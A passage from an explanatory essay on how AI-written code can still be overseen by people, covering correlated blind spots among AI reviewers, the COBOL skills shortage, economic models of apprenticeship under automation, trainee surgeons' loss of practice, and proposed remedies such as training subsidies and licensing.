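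The other partial solution is to have AI review the code, but adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same faults. Suppose AI writes 10,000 changes, 100 of which have serious faults. If one AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults and a second catches 90% of the rest, one is left. But if 30 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the writer and both reviewers share, all 30 survive, along with about one of the other 70. A third reviewer with the same misunderstanding would make almost no difference.

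A human reviewer can therefore be valuable even if the AI catches more faults, as long as the human catches different ones. The nurse would know about the rest rule no matter how many models missed it. Using different models, or showing reviewers only the original request and not the first AI's explanation, might also reduce shared misunderstandings.

AI review may also make people check less. Among the ten developers in Qiao and colleagues' study, the groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. With so few people, this could be chance, and delegating a check makes sense if the AI does it well. But people who delegate testing get less practice at choosing tests, a part of oversight that formal proof and AI review don't fully replace.

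### Did the world run out of COBOL programmers?

Software often outlasts the people who understand it. Banks and governments still run programs in the business language COBOL, and people have worried for decades about who will maintain them. In 2017, Reuters reported that 43% of banking systems used COBOL and that some banks were calling retired programmers back. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had by then spent five years and more than a billion Australian dollars replacing its central system.

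The best-known alarm about scarce programming skills came in April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment claims system and the governor publicly appealed for COBOL programmers. *Built to Last*, an essay by the historian Mar Hicks, later traced the main failure to the website where people filed claims, which used the newer language Java. The old COBOL system behind it kept processing claims.

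Other evidence also points to a real but limited shortage of COBOL programmers. In a 2012 survey by the magazine Computerworld, 46% of respondents had begun to notice one. The US Social Security Administration rehired retired staff to maintain its COBOL programs, according to a 2016 report by Congress's audit office. IBM told Reuters that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in COBOL over twelve years. IBM sells the large computers that run much of this software, so it has an interest in reassuring customers, while companies that sell replacements have an interest in alarming them. Still, employers could train people when they needed to, since a newcomer can learn to write useful COBOL in a few months.

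It takes much longer to learn why a particular system works as it does. Suppose a payroll program gives one extra day of leave to everyone hired before 1987. Any COBOL programmer can find the rule, but determining whether it is a mistake or part of an old union agreement requires someone who remembers the reason or a document that records it.

COBOL systems reached this state gradually, as their authors retired, but a system that an AI wrote and nobody studied can be in it from the first day. Its maintainers will, however, have help that COBOL programmers lacked for most of the language's history. AI can explain unfamiliar code, and this was the most common specific request in SWE-chat, at 18% of prompts. The logging tool behind SWE-chat also saves developers' prompts alongside the code, so a maintainer in 2060 could look up what somebody asked for in 2026, and perhaps why, if the prompt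 included a reason.

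## How will newcomers learn to check AI-written code?

Employers hardly noticed the cost of training the developers who now review code, because the simple code those developers wrote as juniors was useful. Now that AI can write such code for very little money, somebody has to deliberately pay to train new developers.

### The traditional bargain

A junior developer starts with small tasks, such as fixing a form that rejects valid phone numbers. A senior developer corrects the work, and the tasks get harder over several years. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo explains that the master trains the apprentice and in return pays less than the apprentice's work is worth.

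This bargain gets around a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. Almost any software firm can use a good reviewer, so a firm that pays to train one may lose that person to a rival. Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent article *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms used to accept this risk because juniors earned money for them while learning. A law firm, for example, could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

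An invented example shows how AI upsets this. A software firm trains a junior for three years and pays them $100,000 a year. Senior developers spend time worth $30,000 a year teaching the junior. The junior's simple work saves the firm $110,000 a year, until AI can do the same work for $10,000. The junior also does some harder work, worth nothing in the first year, $30,000 in the second and $60,000 in the third.

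| Over three years | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of simple work | $330,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of harder work | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Salary | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Seniors' time | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +$30,000 | −$270,000 |

Suppose ten such firms each need one new senior, and filling the post is worth $600,000 to each firm over the years. Together they would spend $2.7 million on training and get $6 million in value. But once a junior is trained, any firm with an empty post can offer higher pay, and the firm that trained them has to match the offer or lose them. Much of the $600,000 then goes to the new senior, and the firm may never recover the $270,000 it spent on training. Each firm would therefore rather hire a senior trained elsewhere, but if all ten wait to do that, there will be nobody to hire.

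The junior could in principle pay for the training by accepting $10,000 a year instead of $100,000. That might be a good investment, but few graduates could live on $10,000, and a bank that lent them money to live on couldn't repossess the skill if they didn't repay.

### When an apprenticeship survives

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain between one senior and one junior. The junior has no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the senior recovers the cost of teaching through the junior's work and has a reason to draw out the training. In their model, AI raises both what a junior must know to be useful at all and what a fully trained person can produce with its help.

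*Training in the Age of AI* compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as the novice, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make the career collapse.

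A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e comes from. The junior works unpaid for T years, then produces one unit a year and keeps it. Both people discount future income at a rate r, so a unit that arrives in s years is worth e^(−rs) today. A junior who already knows enough to produce more than that could do better by leaving at once. The senior therefore teaches just fast enough that the junior's output is e^(−rs) when s years of training remain. Discounted to the start, each year of the junior's work is worth e^(−rT), so the senior's total gain is

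T × e^(−rT)

The gain is largest when T = 1/r. The junior then starts out producing 1/e, or 37%, of a trained person's output. AI that can do less than this doesn't affect this arrangement. If AI can do more, the senior has to teach the junior up to AI's level immediately and has less left to teach in exchange for work. The results below assume a discount rate of 20% a year.

| AI's output compared with a trained person's | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
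|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 60% | 2.6 years | 1.53 |
| 90% | 6 months | 0.47 |

If teaching takes the equivalent of one year of the senior's output, training is still worthwhile in the second row but not in the third. A higher ceiling can make it worthwhile there too. For example, if AI also doubles what a trained person produces, AI's 90% becomes 45% of the new ceiling, and the senior's gain rises to 3.6 even though the ratio is only 2.2. Training can therefore still be worthwhile when the ratio falls below e, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

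Based on the model, it seems worth tracking how much better an experienced developer with AI performs than AI alone. This is hard to measure because counting lines of code or releases doesn't capture the value of catching a fault.

### What a generation passes on

Garicano and Rayo ask whether training pays for the two people involved. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks what happens to everyone who comes later. People in Ide's model are novices for one period and experts for the next. Experts need routine tasks done and can give them to novices or machines. Novices learn from the experts they work for, and also have ideas of their own. From one generation to the next, society's stock of practical knowledge is multiplied by

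(L + ν)^θ

Here L is how much routine work novices do, ν is the contribution of new ideas, and θ reflects how widely experts differ in skill. Knowledge grows only if L + ν is above one. Experts give novices less work as machines get cheaper. In one of Ide's illustrations, ν is zero and θ is 0.5. When machines cost 1.2, novices do 1.2 units of work and knowledge grows by 9.5% a generation. It grows by 2.5% when machines cost 1.05, and shrinks by at least 13% when they cost 0.75.

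The decline then reinforces itself. Experts who know less have less to teach, so novices demand higher wages, and experts respond by using more machines. Ide finds that the market automates too much of beginners' work because novices can't accept negative wages, even if the training would be worth paying for, and can't tell in advance which experts are worth learning from.

Ide estimates that automating 30% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.35 percentage points. An initial productivity gain of 7% would disappear within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be 14% lower than without AI. Ide presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast. He leaves out any help AI gives with new ideas and assumes that it automates only beginners' tasks, which fits coding agents poorly because they plan and check their own work.

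*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a limit to how little pay juniors can accept. In its model, skills are useful across an industry, and no single firm is large enough to affect how much the industry's workers learn. The same technology at the same price can then lead to either of two outcomes. In one, experienced managers use AI to create new work, beginners learn from it, and some of them become the next skilled managers. In the other, firms automate beginners' work and learning slows, and further cuts in the technology's price can end learning altogether.

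Training can decline even if every market works well. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy where juniors can borrow freely and firms compete perfectly. Cheap automation of junior work lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, because each senior now has more help. In a version of the model where juniors earn $80,000 and seniors $120,000, if AI pushes junior pay down to $72,000, senior pay rises to about $128,700. The two add up to slightly more than before. But for a graduate who values distant senior pay at half its amount, the career's value falls from $140,000 to $136,400, and they may choose another one.

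A much larger saving has the opposite effect. If AI pushed junior pay down to $20,000, senior pay would rise to about $302,000, and the same graduate would value the career at $171,000. AI coding tools are cheap enough for this case to be relevant. But it depends on juniors being able to borrow enough to live on, which Ide doubts.

American data on industrial robots fit the mechanism. Asriyan and colleagues find that in industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened.

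### What happened to trainee surgeons

Robotic surgery shows that trainees can keep their jobs and still get less practice. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a resident (a doctor training to be a surgeon) helps and gradually does more of the operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do most of the work alone. Residents are slower and less precise, so giving them the controls makes the operation longer and riskier for the patient.

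Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn alongside new technology, observed and interviewed surgeons and residents at American teaching hospitals. Ide cites this fieldwork as evidence that residents lost hands-on practice. One chief of surgery told Beane that most new surgeons lacked critical skills.

Only a minority of residents became competent at robotic surgery, and they did it by bending the rules of their training. In a 2019 paper, Beane called this "shadow learning". These residents specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed with videos and simulators when they were supposed to learn by operating. They also took on operations near the limit of their ability, with little supervision.

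The robot disrupted training because the surgeon no longer needed the resident's help, even though the robot could not operate by itself. A senior developer with a coding agent is in much the same position. Developers can learn unofficially more safely than residents can, since they can write programs at home without endangering a patient. But they can't easily practise on a bank's payment system or help diagnose its failures without working there. Learning at home also favours people with more free time.

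### Will the shortage correct itself?

If companies still need senior developers, a shortage of them should make training more rewarding. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, reports that median advertised pay for senior developers in the United States rose from $137,000 to $173,000 between early 2022 and early 2026. Advertised pay for beginners rose from about $95,000 to $114,000, although Asriyan and colleagues' model would predict a fall. The gap therefore widened from about $42,000 to $59,000.

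The wider salary gap gives graduates a stronger reason to seek training. It is a weaker incentive for firms to provide it, because they have to pay the higher salary to keep the people they train. A firm benefits more from training people if some of what they learn is useful only at that firm, such as how its 30-year-old payroll system works.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, predict that junior hiring can recover if AI mainly makes workers more productive. Firms that need fewer people first stop hiring juniors, since they already have enough seniors. As seniors leave, a shortage develops and junior hiring surges. In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors depends on how fast people leave and learn:

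juniors per senior = d_s / ((1 − d_j) × q)

Here d_s and d_j are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough to become a senior. If 5% of seniors and 10% of juniors leave and q is 15%, a firm needs 37 juniors for every 100 seniors. Higher productivity doesn't change that ratio. If AI doubled the speed of learning, 19 juniors would be enough.

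This recovery would come too late for people who try to start a career during the hiring freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". It could also be slow. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that juniors whose learning suffered in 2025 would otherwise have been ready for senior design work between 2030 and 2035. If firms notice a shortage only then, they will need several more years to train replacements.

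*Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, a blog essay, cites the dot-com crash as a precedent. Computer science enrolments fell by as much as half at some American universities, and employers later complained of a shortage. But the crash didn't automate beginners' tasks, so as soon as demand returned, new juniors could again do enough useful work to cover the cost of training them. With AI, the recovery that Friebel and colleagues predict requires firms to keep giving juniors work and to want human seniors. A firm that considers AI review good enough won't notice a shortage of people who could find the AI's mistakes.

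AI could also teach newcomers, as it may have taught the programmers who asked it for explanations while learning Trio. Friebel and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted access to AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores on exams taken without it. Ide adds that novices may see less reason to learn if they expect to rely on AI later. In Ide's model, this problem disappears if people can understand AI's reasoning and learn from it. Ide notes that AI companies have a commercial reason not to allow this, because customers who learn from a system depend on it less.

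Schools can take over part of the training, as engineering schools did when drafting jobs became scarcer. American lawyers once learned mainly in a practising lawyer's office, and most now go to law school first. But law firms still rely on junior work to turn graduates into experts, and doctors still need supervised practice after medical school. Even with longer education, the last stage of learning would probably still take place at work, and students and taxpayers would bear more of the cost.

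### Paying for practice

Regulators in other industries require practice that daily work no longer provides. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) gives the example of US nuclear rules, which require licensed operators to train periodically in simulators for emergencies they rarely meet. Airline pilots also have to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in simulators. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Richard Mitchell for automated work in general. Organisations would add "manual gates" where people do selected steps themselves.

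A software firm could have developers diagnose planted faults without AI for half a day each week. For a developer who costs $12,000 a month, the time would cost about $14,400 a year. The exercises would also show whether reviewers were getting worse, which is hard to see in ordinary work. Nuclear power and aviation show that mandatory practice is workable, but not that it would preserve skill at checking code. Practice at work also helps only people who already have a job, so a firm could meet the requirement without training anyone new.

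Licensing would require a qualified person to approve certain software, such as programs that control medical devices. Firms would then have to employ reviewers even when AI seemed good enough. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, uses radiology to show how strong this effect can be. AI matched radiologists on some tests by 2017, but liability and the variety of real cases kept radiologists involved, and demand for them and their pay are at record highs.

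A licence creates demand for experts but doesn't fund their training. Medicine has residencies for that, and software has no equivalent. Licensing would also raise costs and keep some capable people out. The body that sets American engineering exams introduced a voluntary licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

Subsidised apprenticeships address the firm's loss most directly. Silicon Continent reports that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the three-year example, a refund of 90% of the junior's salary would be $270,000. That would exactly cover the firm's loss, and the public would pay it for each new senior. Firms might also claim the refund for juniors they would have hired anyway, or give juniors work that teaches them little. The article is evidence that a government can pay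 this much, but it doesn't report whether the scheme produced better experts.

Firms could instead share the cost through an industry fund, or ask trainees to accept lower pay after training. Repaying $270,000 over ten years would cost a developer $27,000 a year and make it harder for them to leave a bad employer. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. They warn that a tax on all AI use would also discourage the uses that create work for beginners.

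A firm can also reserve work for juniors. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests starting people as supervisors and correctors of AI, but leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign careers this way. This is probably the cheapest option, because somebody has to check the output anyway. But beginners may not recognise a fault in code they couldn't have written.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes a more demanding model, in which juniors become experts only if they do work that AI can't yet do, without help and with responsibility for the result. The firm accepts lower-quality work while they learn. The model probably goes too far in ruling out practice on easier work, since people can learn from simulators even though nobody needs the results. A junior could write a small change by hand, compare it with AI's version and explain the differences to a senior. This would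 take time but wouldn't put users at risk.

No one has tested whether any of these remedies makes beginners good at checking AI-written code. Subsidies and reserved work still suit the problem better than licensing or manual practice alone, because they give people without experience a way to get it.

### What employers and universities did in 2025 and 2026

Many employers responded by asking for more experience. Silicon Continent quotes a New York Times column in which a technology executive said their company had stopped hiring engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach. Some executives disagreed publicly. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that replacing juniors with AI was "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because ten years later nobody would have learned anything.

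Employers also changed what they asked of the beginners they did hire. *Junior Roles Lost the Work That Taught Judgment* (2026) cites a survey by NACE, an American association for graduate recruitment, which found that more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills. That share had nearly tripled since autumn 2025. Nearly 60% of employers gave interns projects that used AI. The survey covers all kinds of jobs, however, and using AI on a project is different from learning to judge its output.

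Universities seem to have moved more slowly. The same article cites a report by the careers platform Handshake, in which 58% of final-year students said they would need stronger AI skills, but only 28% said their course had meaningfully included AI. In *Now's the Time*, Sekharan and Thiruvathukal (2026) write that computer science degrees have changed only incrementally. The two professors want students to keep writing, reading and debugging code, because people can't audit what they don't understand. They also want students to run real systems for real users, within a budget, and analyse what went wrong. This would teach more about oversight than programming exercises do, but it is still a proposal, and it would need staff who have run such systems themselves.

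### Who would hold the skill?

If firms keep hiring few juniors, a shrinking group of senior developers will have most of the skill needed to oversee AI-written code. Suppose 1,000 people can review a certain kind of system and 5% of them leave each year. Keeping the number steady takes 50 newcomers a year. If only 20 arrive, about 760 reviewers remain after ten years and 615 after twenty. The early decline is easy to miss, especially if AI helps each reviewer do more. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that a smaller pool of evaluators makes each check more expensive, so people stop checking work they would once have checked.

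Licensing or strict liability would probably create a profession of specialist reviewers, concentrated where failures are most harmful. Hospitals and banks could afford them, but a small charity might not. The rules would have to test skill, because a person can sign off on code without understanding it. In Garicano's model, this danger arises if AI is cheap and capable but every task still needs a person. Everyone then has work, but deep knowledge adds less to pay, so people would have less reason to spend years acquiring it.

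AI companies could end up with much of the skill in checking code if customers rely on their models to both write and check it. These companies can study failures across millions of uses and afford the most expensive experts. But a hospital, for example, would depend on its supplier to find the supplier's own mistakes, and independent auditors would need to recruit from the same small group of experts. The companies also have to replace their own senior staff, and at Anthropic junior staff have already become a smaller share of technical employees.

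Keeping the skill in a broad profession would cost the most, since universities would have to teach oversight and many firms would have to train people whom rivals could hire. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers. If 5% of them left each year and each replacement cost $270,000 to train, as in the example, training would cost about $23 billion a year. That is a little under a tenth of what employers now spend on developers, at $144,000 a year each.
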